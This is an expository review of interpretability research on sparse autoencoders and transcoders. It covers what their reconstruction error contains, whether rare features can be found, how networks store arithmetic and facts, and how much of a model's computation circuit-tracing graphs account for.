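If unlearned features were the main source of nonlinear error, that error should shrink as larger dictionaries learn more features. It did not shrink in the middle layers. This suggests that unlearned features are mostly in the linear part of the error, but it does not show what the nonlinear part is.

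### Features the dictionary has not learned

If part of the error comes from features the SAE didn't learn, an SAE trained only on one kind of text should learn more of the features that matter for that text. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, trained SAEs on layer 20 activations of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers. They compared these SAEs with the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google had trained on general text.

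The medical SAEs explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance at every sparsity level, and inserting them did less damage to the model's predictions. The medical SAEs had latents for topics such as infectious mononucleosis and disorders of taste, while the clearest Gemma Scope latents on the same material included ones for the word "often" and forms of the verb "get".

The remaining error also changed as the account of unlearned features predicts. It was smaller, and a linear formula predicted less of both its size and its direction. O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the medical SAEs had captured much of the linear structure that the general ones miss, so the remaining error was more purely nonlinear.

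It is unclear, however, whether the nonlinear error grew only as a share of the total error, which shrank, or also as a share of the activation. The paper describes it as a share of the error, but its measure is a share of the activation's variance.

Part of the gain may also come from the uniformity of the text. About 183,000 of the 195,000 examples came from a single collection of medical entrance-exam questions in the same format, and an SAE trained on such text can learn its format as well as its medical content. The study shows that a general SAE's error contains learnable structure, but it does not estimate how much of the error on varied text is learnable.

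An SAE with no latent for a feature can also capture part of that feature in another latent. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) works out which patterns can stay in the error once no small change to the dictionary would improve it. A feature that varies widely while the dictionary's latents are all off can stay in the error. But if the missing feature is "labrador", which is present only when "dog" is, a dictionary with a "dog" latent has to mix some of the labrador direction into that latent.

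Suppose "dog" and "labrador" both have strength 1, their directions are at right angles, and 20% of dogs are labradors. A pure "dog" latent gives a squared error of 1 for labradors and 0 for other dogs, or 0.2 on average. If the latent's direction includes 0.2 of the labrador direction, the error is $0.8^2$ for labradors and $0.2^2$ for other dogs, or 0.16 on average. Training will therefore push the latent toward the mixture. The missing labrador feature is then partly in the error and partly in a latent that a researcher would label "dog".

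This reasoning holds for the data an SAE was trained on. In the paper's tests, SAEs trained on web text broke the condition on code at every dictionary size, so their errors contained patterns that training on code would have captured. Like the medical study, this result suggests that part of the unreconstructed activity comes from a mismatch between the training text and the test text.

### Dense activity

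Dense activity is spread over many directions at once on most tokens, so an SAE can't represent it with only a few features, even if its dictionary contains all the right directions. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this for an idealized SAE with an L1 penalty.

Their activation has a single strong cue, such as the one a model might have for the word "wait" in a chain of reasoning, plus a random component of total size $b$ spread evenly over $n$ other directions. The dictionary contains exactly these directions, so without a penalty the reconstruction would be perfect. With a penalty of weight $\lambda$, the SAE subtracts $\lambda/2$ from every strength and sets anything smaller to zero. The larger $n$ is, the smaller the random component is in each direction, and the more of it falls below this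 cutoff. On average, the squared size of the part that the SAE recovers is at most

$$b^2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{n}}{2b}$$

where $u$ is the cutoff divided by the typical size in one direction. With $b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cutoff is 0.25, and the formula gives these values:

| Directions | Typical size in each | Share of the dense part recovered |
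|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | at most 48% |
| 64 | 0.125 | at most 5% |
| 256 | 0.06 | less than 0.01% |

A cue of strength 1 would be reconstructed at 0.75. The SAE therefore keeps most of the cue and loses nearly all of the random component, although the two are equally large in total. The paper also proves a similar result for TopK SAEs, which have no such cutoff.

When every strength in the dense component falls below the cutoff, the error contains that component unchanged. That part of the error is a linear function of the activation, so a matrix could predict it. This supports Engels and colleagues' suggestion that dense activity ends up in the linear error, and it could explain why their extrapolation left some linear error even for enormous dictionaries.

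The theorem shows that sparse methods would miss dense activity, but not that real networks have much of it. The paper describes its model as simplified and its value as motivational. The model uses random numbers to represent the many ways of phrasing the same chain of reasoning, and it does not include how an SAE learns its dictionary.

Many SAEs have latents that fire on a large share of tokens, and these give some evidence about dense activity in real networks. Researchers have worried that such latents are flaws of training. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that they tend to come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent activity that goes both ways along one direction.

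When Sun and Stolfo removed the directions that dense latents cover and retrained the SAEs, few new dense latents appeared. If dense latents were a side effect of training, we would expect them to come back in other directions. Sun and Stolfo also identified functions for many of these latents, such as tracking position in the text, marking parts of speech and adjusting the confidence of the model's predictions.

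So dense activity can be useful to a network, and the dense part of the error may not be noise. But these latents are part of the reconstruction, not the error. An SAE can include a few of them, but representing 200 dense directions would take up to 200 active latents on every token, more than most published SAEs allow. We still don't know how many dense directions remain in the error or whether they have similar functions.

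### Curved and multidimensional features

Some concepts don't fit on a single line. The days of the week come in a cycle, and colors vary in both hue and lightness. If a network represents such a concept as a curve or surface, researchers call the shape a manifold. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for such shapes in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B by feeding the model sentences that differed in only one value, such as a day, a year or a temperature. The activations formed smooth curves and surfaces on which similar values lay close together.

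Another experiment tested whether the model uses these shapes. Gradually moving an activation from the typical position for "Wednesday" to the one for "Thursday" smoothly changed the probabilities of the model's answers. This probably would not have happened if the curve were only a by-product of the sentences used in the study.

Shi and colleagues caution that curvature alone does not establish a permanent floor for an SAE's reconstruction error. For example, four latents pointing up, down, left and right can exactly reproduce every point on a circle, with at most two active at a time. An SAE limited to one active latent can approximate each point by spreading many latents around the circle and using the nearest. Seven evenly spaced latents would leave 6.5% of the variance unexplained, 24 would leave 0.6%, and the error would keep falling toward zero as the number grew.

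Curvature can still make an explanation harder to read. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In compact capture, a small group of latents covers the whole shape, as the four latents do for the circle.
- In shattering, each latent covers its own small region.
- In dilution, many partly redundant latents overlap, and no small group accounts for the shape.

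In tests on artificial data that mixed 48 known shapes, the number of active latents determined which of these happened. The team then trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct each shape. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so the team concluded that real SAEs dilute manifolds.

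When the inputs were calendar years, most of the SAEs had some latents that fired on years with a particular last digit and others that carried information about the decade. Goodfire, the interpretability company where much of the work took place, gives temperature as another example in its summary, *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* A latent for cold weather fires at one end of the curve, and a latent for extreme heat fires at the other.

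SAEs, then, mostly do reconstruct these shapes. The team studied only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and it argues that a good reconstruction must preserve the shapes. But a researcher who reads latents one by one will miss the connection between the pieces, finding a few dozen separate facts about years and no sign that the network has a timeline. The study provides less evidence about the remaining variance, because the team found its shapes by choosing concepts in advance.

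Manifolds could still enlarge the remainder indirectly, by using up latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat training as dividing a fixed number of latents among features. When all features are simple on-off directions, each new latent goes to the most common feature that still lacks one. But if each additional latent on a common manifold lowers the loss slightly, the SAE may reduce its loss more by covering that manifold ever more finely than by learning a rare feature.

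Which of these happens depends on two rates. Let the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and let the loss on a manifold covered by $n$ latents fall as $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the number of latents, $N$. If it is smaller, the number grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

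Michaud and colleagues do not know which case applies to real SAEs, because nobody has measured either rate reliably. Their best evidence is reassuring. When they trained small SAEs on points that were all equally far from the center of a sphere, the loss kept falling slowly as they added thousands of latents. But when the distance varied, as it does if a feature can be stronger or weaker, the SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension, as in the circle with four latents. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength the more realistic case.

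They also looked for signs of crowding in real dictionaries, where latents that divide up one small shape should point in nearly the same direction. Few latents in Gemma Scope SAEs had such close neighbors, but a meaningful fraction did in an SAE for the image classifier InceptionV1, though some of those may have been duplicates. So far, then, there is little evidence that manifolds crowd out rarer features on a large scale in language models.

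### Products of features

A network may also represent something extra when two features occur together. *Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, 2026) gives the example of "surprise", which suggests joy next to "birthday" and anxiety next to "diagnosis". An SAE reconstructs activity as a sum of latents, each with its own fixed direction, so it can't represent the extra part unless it has a separate latent for each combination.

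Claflin trained an SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, and then trained a second network to predict the SAE's error from its latents. The second network used linear terms, each depending on a single latent, and products of pairs of latents. Together, these terms reduced the error by about 23%. The linear terms made up 95.5% of the correction by size, and the products 4.5%.

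The products therefore account for roughly 1% of the error. Even the linear gain is probably weak evidence about what networks represent. A linear correction adds a fixed vector $v_i$ for each unit of latent $i$, which amounts to changing the latent's direction from $d_i$ to $d_i + v_i$. A fully trained SAE should already have the best directions for the latents it uses, so this correction should reduce its error very little. But this comparison kept only the SAE's 250 strongest latents, and the SAE's error was 0.367, compared with 0.136 when Claflin first trained it. Much of the linear gain may have come from repairing the damage caused by that restriction.

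A later version trained the SAE and both corrections together and lowered the reconstruction error by 41% compared with an ordinary SAE. It also brought the model's predictions closer to the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence fell by 8.6% with the products alone and by 50.9% with the linear terms alone, and using both increased the reduction only to 51.9%.

One researcher ran these experiments on one layer of a small model, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text, so the exact shares may differ for other models, layers or text. The experiments also covered only pairs of features that the SAE had already learned. The error would still include products that involve a missing feature, and combinations of three or more features that pairs can't approximate.

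## Are most features too rare to find?

Claude can answer questions about small coffee shops in San Francisco and about which of the city's streets cross, but the largest SAE that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for only some of the city's neighborhoods. In Anthropic's informal *Circuits Updates* (July 2024), interpretability researcher Chris Olah used this gap to estimate how many features the SAE had missed. A neighborhood presumably contains at least a hundred shops, streets and parks. If Claude has a feature for each of them, it has at least a hundred times as many features as the 13 million the SAE had found, and the missing ones appear in text correspondingly less often.

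Olah pointed to other signs of very rare features. Claude can identify him, but the SAE was far from having a latent for him. Claude may also have features that fire only on particular passages it has memorized. Olah called features too rare to extract the "dark matter" of neural networks, after the matter that astronomers detect only by its influence. (Engels and colleagues use the term for all unexplained variance.) He suggested that most features might be too rare to extract, although each would matter less because the network seldom uses it.

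The argument assumes that knowing about a shop requires a feature for that shop. A network might instead identify rare things by combining common features. For example, Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. The factor of a hundred is also a guess based on features for places such as neighborhoods, which contain many smaller things, and it may not apply to a feature for commas.

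### How common must a concept be?

Templeton and colleagues tested how completely their three SAEs covered particular subjects. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a phrase such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and took the five most active latents on its last token. Claude then described what each latent responds to, and a person judged whether the description singled out the concept. A latent for mid-20th-century physicists did not count, but one for such physicists and "especially Richard Feynman" barely counted.

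Claude could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but only about 60% of the boroughs had a corresponding latent, even in the largest SAE.

To see what determines whether a concept gets a latent, the team tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four groups: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts that a single unambiguous word can express, and estimated each one's frequency by searching for the word in text similar to the SAEs' training data. This method overcounts a few concepts, such as the element lead. Elements that appeared often in the text almost always had a latent, and rare ones did not. Larger SAEs had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency cutoff was similar in all four groups.

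If $A$ is the number of working latents in an SAE, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when it appeared slightly less often than

$$\text{once in every } A \text{ tokens}$$

The largest SAE had about 12 million working latents, so its cutoff was a little rarer than once in 12 million tokens. The curves for the three SAEs roughly coincided after the team rescaled them by $A$. If this pattern continues, an SAE would need about a billion working latents to have a latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

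A larger SAE would also need more training text. If a feature must appear some fixed number of times in the text for an SAE to learn it, the text must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Training an SAE with 100 times the latents on 100 times the text would take 10,000 times the computation. If the text needed grows at the slower rate that Gao and colleagues measured, it would take about 2,000 times the computation. Templeton's team expects that extracting every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude.

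These tests can't show whether a rare concept lacks a latent because it seldom appeared in the SAE's training text or because Claude represents it poorly, since that text closely resembled Claude's own. O'Neill and colleagues' results with medical SAEs suggest that the SAE's training text matters a lot.

Some of the extra latents in a larger dictionary cover subjects that a smaller one already covers. The smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven more specific ones. But the two larger SAEs also had a group of latents about earthquakes with no equivalent in the smallest.

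*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that as a dictionary grows, it recovers more of the network's features, starting with the most common. Features found by a small SAE should therefore reappear in every larger one, and a large enough SAE should contain both a general feature and its more specific versions. The paper compares the features that persist to concepts that nearly every language has a word for, such as "river" and "knee". Researchers can check the prediction by training SAEs of several sizes on the same text. But the training text also shapes an SAE's dictionary, so a feature could persist because it is common in that text rather than because it is fundamental to the network.

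### What share would the rare features hold?

Even if most features are rare, they need not account for much of what the network does. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a model has 1.3 billion features, a hundred times the number Olah cited, and that frequency falls as 1/rank. The second most common feature then occurs half as often as the first, and the millionth occurs a millionth as often. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, known as Zipf's law. The $n$ most common of $N$ features account for this share of all occurrences:

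$$\frac{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{N}} \approx \frac{\ln n + 0.58}{\ln N + 0.58}$$

For $n$ = 13 million and $N$ = 1.3 billion, this is 16.96 / 21.56, or 79%. The other 99% of the features account for the remaining 21%.

If the most common feature is present on every token, an average token has about 17 of the common features and 4 to 5 of the rare ones. Each rare feature almost never appears, but if features occur independently, only about one token in a hundred has no rare features.

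Each tenfold increase in dictionary size adds only about 11 percentage points of coverage, so covering 90% of occurrences would take 150 million working latents, and covering 95% would take about 440 million.

The answer changes a great deal with the steepness of the decline. The table uses the same invented 1.3 billion features but lets frequency fall as rank to some other power:

| Frequency falls as | Share of occurrences from the most common 1% | Share from the other 99% |
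|---|---|---|
| 1 / rank^0.57 | 14% | 86% |
| 1 / rank^0.74 | 30% | 70% |
| 1 / rank | 79% | 21% |
| 1 / rank^1.2 | 98% | 2% |
| 1 / rank^1.5 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

In the first three rows, the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that very many rare items together make up a large share of the total. In the last row, an SAE could leave out 99% of the features and miss almost nothing.

A share of occurrences is not a share of variance or loss. Rare features might be stronger when they are present, or might matter more to the prediction. For instance, recognizing one particular person's name can settle the next token, while recognizing a comma seldom does. Training an SAE doesn't take this into account. In the model by Michaud and colleagues, when all features are simply on or off, giving a latent to feature $i$ lowers the SAE's loss by

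$$p_i\,(1-\lambda)$$

where $p_i$ is the feature's frequency and $\lambda$ is the penalty for an active latent. How much the network relies on the feature does not enter into it.

Even if there are many rare features, they probably don't account for everything an SAE misses, because unlearned features don't seem to explain most of its nonlinear error.

### Has anyone measured the tail?

Researchers don't have a list of a network's true features, so they count how often latents fire. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that latent frequencies in existing open SAEs closely fit a version of Zipf's law. The fit was best for latents ranked between 100 and 20,000.

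*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also found a power law in the middle of the range, where frequency was inversely proportional to rank raised to a power between 1.00 and 1.20. The rarest latents fired even less often than the power law predicts. The average squared strength of the latents, which is closer to a measure of variance, followed the same pattern.

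Michaud and colleagues measured flatter slopes in two Gemma Scope SAEs, for latents ranked between 100 and 10,000. The exponent was 0.74 in an SAE with 16,000 latents and 0.57 in one with 32,000. In the illustration above, the rarest 99% of features account for 86% of the occurrences if the exponent is 0.57, but only 2% if it is 1.20. So we can't tell from the published measurements whether the tail is heavy, even if we assume that a slope measured over a few thousand latents continues for a billion features.

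Michaud and colleagues also misinterpret their measured slopes. Their formula has frequency falling as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and they read the slopes as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7. Under that formula, however, an exponent of 0.74 gives an $\alpha$ of −0.26, and an exponent of 0.57 gives −0.43. These values imply a much heavier tail than theirs do, but they also make it less likely that manifolds crowd out rarer features, which is a problem the paper worries about.

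They also make a second estimate, which they call highly speculative. If features are the units that a language model learns one by one as it grows, the rate at which larger models improve should reflect how common those units are. Published figures for that rate give an $\alpha$ between 0.07 and 0.34. In the illustration, the rarest 99% of features would then account for 11% to 0.3% of occurrences.

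A latent's frequency can differ from that of the feature it stands for. For example, a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors fires less often than the "dog" feature occurs. The sharp drop among the rarest latents might mean that the network has few very rare features, or only that SAEs learn such features badly.

Other studies assume the shape of the tail. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial activations with known features, uses a Zipf distribution by default, on the grounds that concepts in natural data follow power laws. The Feature Choice SAEs in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation* use Zipf's law to set in advance how many tokens each latent may fire on, so their latent frequencies are not evidence for that law.

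*Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should give more weight to whether SAEs find the same features each time, used a different tail in its artificial data. Frequency fell as rank^−1.05 down to rank 40,000 and as rank^−30 after that. An item at rank 80,000 is about a billion times rarer than one at rank 40,000, so there is practically no tail to find. In a separate experiment with clustered data, nearly all of the dictionary went to the most common clusters. With 10,000 latents, those that fired more often were more reproducible across training runs, but this relationship was weak with 80 or 160 latents. Rare latents may therefore be less trustworthy as well as harder to obtain.

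The London boroughs are good evidence that Claude represents more than its SAEs found. They are much weaker evidence of how many features are missing or how much of the network's activity those features account for.

### Could cheaper training reach them?

In Anthropic's note, Olah considered it very uncertain but not impossible that someone will find a way to train dictionaries orders of magnitude more efficiently. Templeton and colleagues suggested two ways to do this. One is to use less compute per latent, perhaps by splitting the dictionary into parts and running only some of them on each input. The other is to learn more from each token, for instance by using gradients, which show how changes in an activation would affect the model's output.

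*Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) tests a method of the second kind, which changes how an SAE chooses its active latents and learns its dictionary. On the rarest quarter of the features in artificial data, the method averaged an F1 score of 0.95 over three training runs, with almost no dead latents. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines how often a latent is right when it fires with how often it fires when it should. An SAE that used matching pursuit, an older step-by-step way of choosing latents, also kept nearly all of its latents alive but recovered the features less well. Having few dead latents therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found the right features.

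This result is encouraging for rare features on a small scale. But the benchmark's data had 16,384 true features, and the paper's tests of learning speed gave the SAE the same number of latents. For a real model, nobody knows the right number of latents, and it may be tens of thousands of times larger. The paper also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, but there is no list of the rare features in real activations to check the results against.

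A better method would still need examples to learn from. A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would appear only about 40 times in the 40 billion tokens used to train the largest GPT-4 SAE. Researchers can find more examples by collecting text on a chosen subject, as they did for the medical SAEs, but only for subjects they already know they want to study.

### Many narrow rules

Networks may also perform many narrow computations. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four openly available language models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They wanted to know whether the models use a general procedure, as a person does when subtracting digit by digit, or have memorized the answers.

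The researchers first found a circuit by swapping in the activity of attention heads and MLPs from a different prompt and seeing how the answer changed. In Llama 3 8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and the MLPs in the second half of the network compute the answer. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average, the circuit scored 96% for faithfulness. They used only prompts that the model answers correctly.

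They then looked inside these MLPs. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness on each of the four operations. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. One fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when a number falls within a certain interval. Several of them each raise the score of 158 slightly, and their combined effect, rather than any single rule, makes it the highest.

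To test this account, the researchers defined types of rule by hand and assigned a neuron to a type if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the prompts the rule predicts. This classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. The researchers could not identify a pattern in the others.

Deleting all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the matching prompts by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and the drop was usually smaller on other prompts. Accuracy did not fall further partly because other rules still supported the right answer and partly because some neurons do not fire on every prompt their rule covers. Deleting neurons from several of the rules that apply to a prompt lowered accuracy much more than deleting the same number from unrelated rules.

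The models' mistakes are also what we would expect from a collection of rough rules. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 prompts that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but those neurons together contributed slightly less to the correct answer. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, the rules built up gradually, and there was no sign that another mechanism had done the arithmetic earlier.

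An explanation of this circuit is long even though it covers only a few kinds of short arithmetic problem. We can describe the digit-by-digit method in a paragraph, but the network's method uses thousands of neurons per operation, and about 45% of the important neurons for each operation matter only for that one. This does not show a heavy tail, because the team found that a small share of the neurons accounted for most of the computation, and each rule applies to many prompts. The result may also depend on how these models read numbers. They treat a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it harder to work digit by digit.

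Factual recall has a similar structure. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) studied prompts such as one asking which country the Colosseum is in. They found several independent mechanisms that each push toward the right answer, none of them sufficient alone. An explanation that describes only the strongest mechanism would leave out part of what produces the answer.

### Facts as a lookup table

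A long list seems hardest to avoid for facts, because knowing one fact often doesn't help with the next. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how Pythia-2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football. They narrowed the lookup down to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons in total. These layers take in the tokens of the athlete's name and produce an activation from which the sport can be read off with a linear formula.

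Then they tried to explain how those layers do it. One hypothesis was that the first few layers turn each name into an arbitrary code, as different as possible from every other name's code, and that later neurons look up the sport for each code. If so, nobody should be able to read the sport from the early layers' activations, since an arbitrary code carries no information about sports. But the sport became steadily easier to read from layer to layer, so the strict version of the hypothesis was wrong. Looser versions were difficult to confirm or rule out. After six or seven months of full-time work, the team largely gave up, though they did not claim the problem is impossible. They also acknowledged that 1,500 facts are too few to pin down the roles of 50,000 neurons.

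In a later post in the series, the Google DeepMind team argued that the failure should not be surprising. They distinguish microfeatures, which identify one example or a few closely related ones, from macrofeatures, which many examples share. "Is LeBron James" is a microfeature, and "first name is George" is a macrofeature. In a pure memorization task, no macrofeature of the input helps predict the answer, because if one did, the network could generalize from it.

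It follows that the steps between input and answer have no general meaning either. Each neuron still has an exact description on a finite list of athletes, namely its output for each of them:

$$3 \times \text{is LeBron James} + 1 \times \text{is Aaron Judge} + \dots$$

This is a lookup table. The network adds up many such tables, and training has found ones whose sum gives the right sport for each athlete. The description is complete, but it is at least as long as the list of facts, and it doesn't divide the computation into steps a person could follow.

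An SAE with a latent for every athlete would do little to change this. Nanda and colleagues guess that a very wide SAE might find such latents, though they did not train any SAEs for the project. A latent for Michael Jordan would show that the network had recognized him, but not how its weights connect him to basketball. The researchers suggest leaving the lookup unexplained and studying how later layers use the result, such as the direction that represents playing basketball.

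The argument strictly applies only to tasks that are pure memorization, and few real tasks are. The DeepMind team's example is English plurals, where adding "s" works for most nouns but "child" is an exception the model must memorize. In such cases researchers can hope to find the general rule inside the network, while the exceptions remain a list. Even the athlete task was not a perfect test of pure memorization, because some surnames give a clue to the sport, and the model may also pick up on a name's cultural origin. Researchers don't know how much of a language model's ability consists of rules and how much consists of exceptions, and they can't learn this from a study of 1,500 athletes in three sports.

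## How much of a single answer can circuit tracing follow?

Researchers can try to explain how a model produced one particular answer even without a list of everything it knows. In circuit tracing, they work backward from the model's predicted token to the tokens of the prompt and draw the steps in between as an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of the method that several later teams have adopted.

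### Building the graph

Researchers usually build these graphs from transcoders instead of SAEs, because a transcoder imitates an MLP and can take its place. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) built circuits from such dictionaries. Ameisen's team used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The CLT's version of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

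$$\hat{y}_\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\ell' \to \ell}\, z_{\ell'}$$

where $z_{\ell'}$ holds the strengths of the latents at layer $\ell'$, and $W_{\ell' \to \ell}$ holds the directions in which they write to layer $\ell$.

To trace one answer, the researchers:

1. run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns (how much each head attends to each token) and its normalization factors;
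2. replace the MLPs with the CLT;
3. add an error node at every layer and token position, equal to the recorded MLP output minus the CLT's version of it;
4. hold the attention patterns and normalization factors at their recorded values;
5. calculate how strongly each token, latent and error node affects each later latent and the output.

After step 4, the only nonlinear step left is the threshold that a latent must pass to become active. The influence of node $s$ on node $t$ is therefore the product $a_s w_{s \to t}$, where $a_s$ is the strength of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is a weight that is fixed for this prompt. The sum of these products over all earlier nodes is exactly the input that $t$ receives before its threshold.

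Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial Anthropic model. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". In the graph, latents for Dallas activate latents for Texas, which combine with latents for capitals to raise the score of "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut that skips the Texas step.

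### Why the graph always matches the model

The error nodes guarantee that the graph reproduces the model's output on the prompt used to build it. Each one is the difference between a recorded MLP output and the CLT's reconstruction of it, so adding the two gives the recorded output. Each layer therefore passes on the same vector as in the original model, and the final probabilities match.

The graph would end in the right probabilities however bad the transcoder was, because the error nodes make up the difference. If the transcoder's output were always zero, each error node would carry the MLP's entire output, and the graph would explain nothing about the MLPs. Nobody can interpret an error node, and it has no incoming links, so a path that leads back to one stops there.

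The match also holds for only one input because the error terms are specific to it, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" would require a new graph with new error nodes. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, a formula that agrees with a function at one point and drifts from it elsewhere. They add that even on the original prompt, the rebuilt model may reach the same numbers by a different mechanism.

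A harder test is to leave out the error nodes and run the model with only the CLT in place of its MLPs. Ameisen's team did this with an 18-layer research model and a CLT of 10 million latents. The altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the prompts. To exclude trivial predictions, the team used only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence. The match rate would probably be higher on ordinary text, which contains many easy tokens.

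The CLT's reconstruction error in this model averaged about 11.5%, with 88 active latents per token, but errors compound from layer to layer when the altered model runs. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents and a reconstruction error of 21.7%, even with 235 active latents per token.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen's team uses two scores to measure how much of a graph's influence comes from latents rather than error nodes. Both take the absolute values of the influences entering each node and scale them to add up to 1. The weight of a path is the product of the scaled values along it.

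The replacement score is the share of path weight that runs from the prompt's tokens to the output without passing through an error node. The completeness score looks at each latent, and the output, separately. It measures what share of the node's input comes from tokens and latents, and averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, write the two scores as

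$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e} B_e, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_v f_v}{\sum_v B_v}$$

where $e$ runs over the prompt's tokens and $v$ over the latents and the output. $B$ is a node's total influence on the output along all paths (1 for the output itself), and $f_v$ is the share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes.

Suppose a single token activates latent 1, which activates latent 2, which determines the output. Each of the last three nodes gets 80% of its input from the node before it and 20% from an error node:

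- The replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.51.
- The completeness score is 0.8, because every node's own input is 80% explained.

With ten such steps, completeness would still be 0.8, but the replacement score would fall to 0.11. The position of an error matters too. If latent 1 got half of its input from an error node, and latent 2 and the output got none of theirs from error nodes, the replacement score would be 0.5 and the completeness score 0.83.

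Real graphs show the same effect. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the research model completes with "telephone", a CLT scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents scored 0.78 and 0.37. A CLT's latents can write to many layers, so its graphs have shorter paths, with fewer steps at which influence can be lost to error nodes.

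Ignoring signs can make an error node look less important than it is. Suppose one latent contributes +10 to a node, another contributes −9, and an error node contributes +1. The node's total input is 2, and the error node contributes half of it. But the scores add absolute values, which total 20, so the error node's share is 5%.

The scores also count every latent as explained, whether or not anyone understands it. Addition is a good test of understanding because researchers can check a latent's behavior on every possible problem. Ameisen's team found many mistakes in the labels it had given addition latents based on text examples alone. For instance, it had labeled one latent as firing on any sum ending in 5, but that latent fires when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9.

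Researchers can avoid error nodes by tracing the model's own neurons, because without a dictionary there is no reconstruction error. *ADAG* (2026) does this with a graph of tokens, MLP neurons and outputs. But neurons are usually harder to interpret than latents, so *ADAG* tries to make them easier to understand by automatically grouping those with similar roles and describing each group in words.

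### What is left in a graph that people can read

A full graph is too large to read. It has around a hundred active latents per token position, and its links can number in the millions even for a short prompt. Ameisen's team therefore prunes it, keeping the nodes and links with the most influence on the output. The scores then count the removed nodes as error. For a prompt that asks the model to complete the acronym of the invented "International Advanced Security Group", the trade-off was as follows:

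| Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

The team's default setting gives the graph with 55 nodes. The diagrams in the two Anthropic papers are simpler still. The researchers group related latents by hand and leave out parts they consider necessary but boring, such as latents that indicate a prompt is about math. They chose not to measure how much of the model's output these diagrams account for.

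Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a rough, subjective estimate of something they describe as hard to quantify, and it doesn't come from a random sample of text. They say that even in the successful cases, their findings capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic likewise says in its public summary that the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, even on short, simple prompts.

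The quarter and the 50% measure different things. A graph can be satisfying even if the CLT without error nodes would give a different answer, because the researchers only need to recognize the main steps. A graph can also score well but be unsatisfying, for instance because its latents are too specific to combine into a clear explanation.

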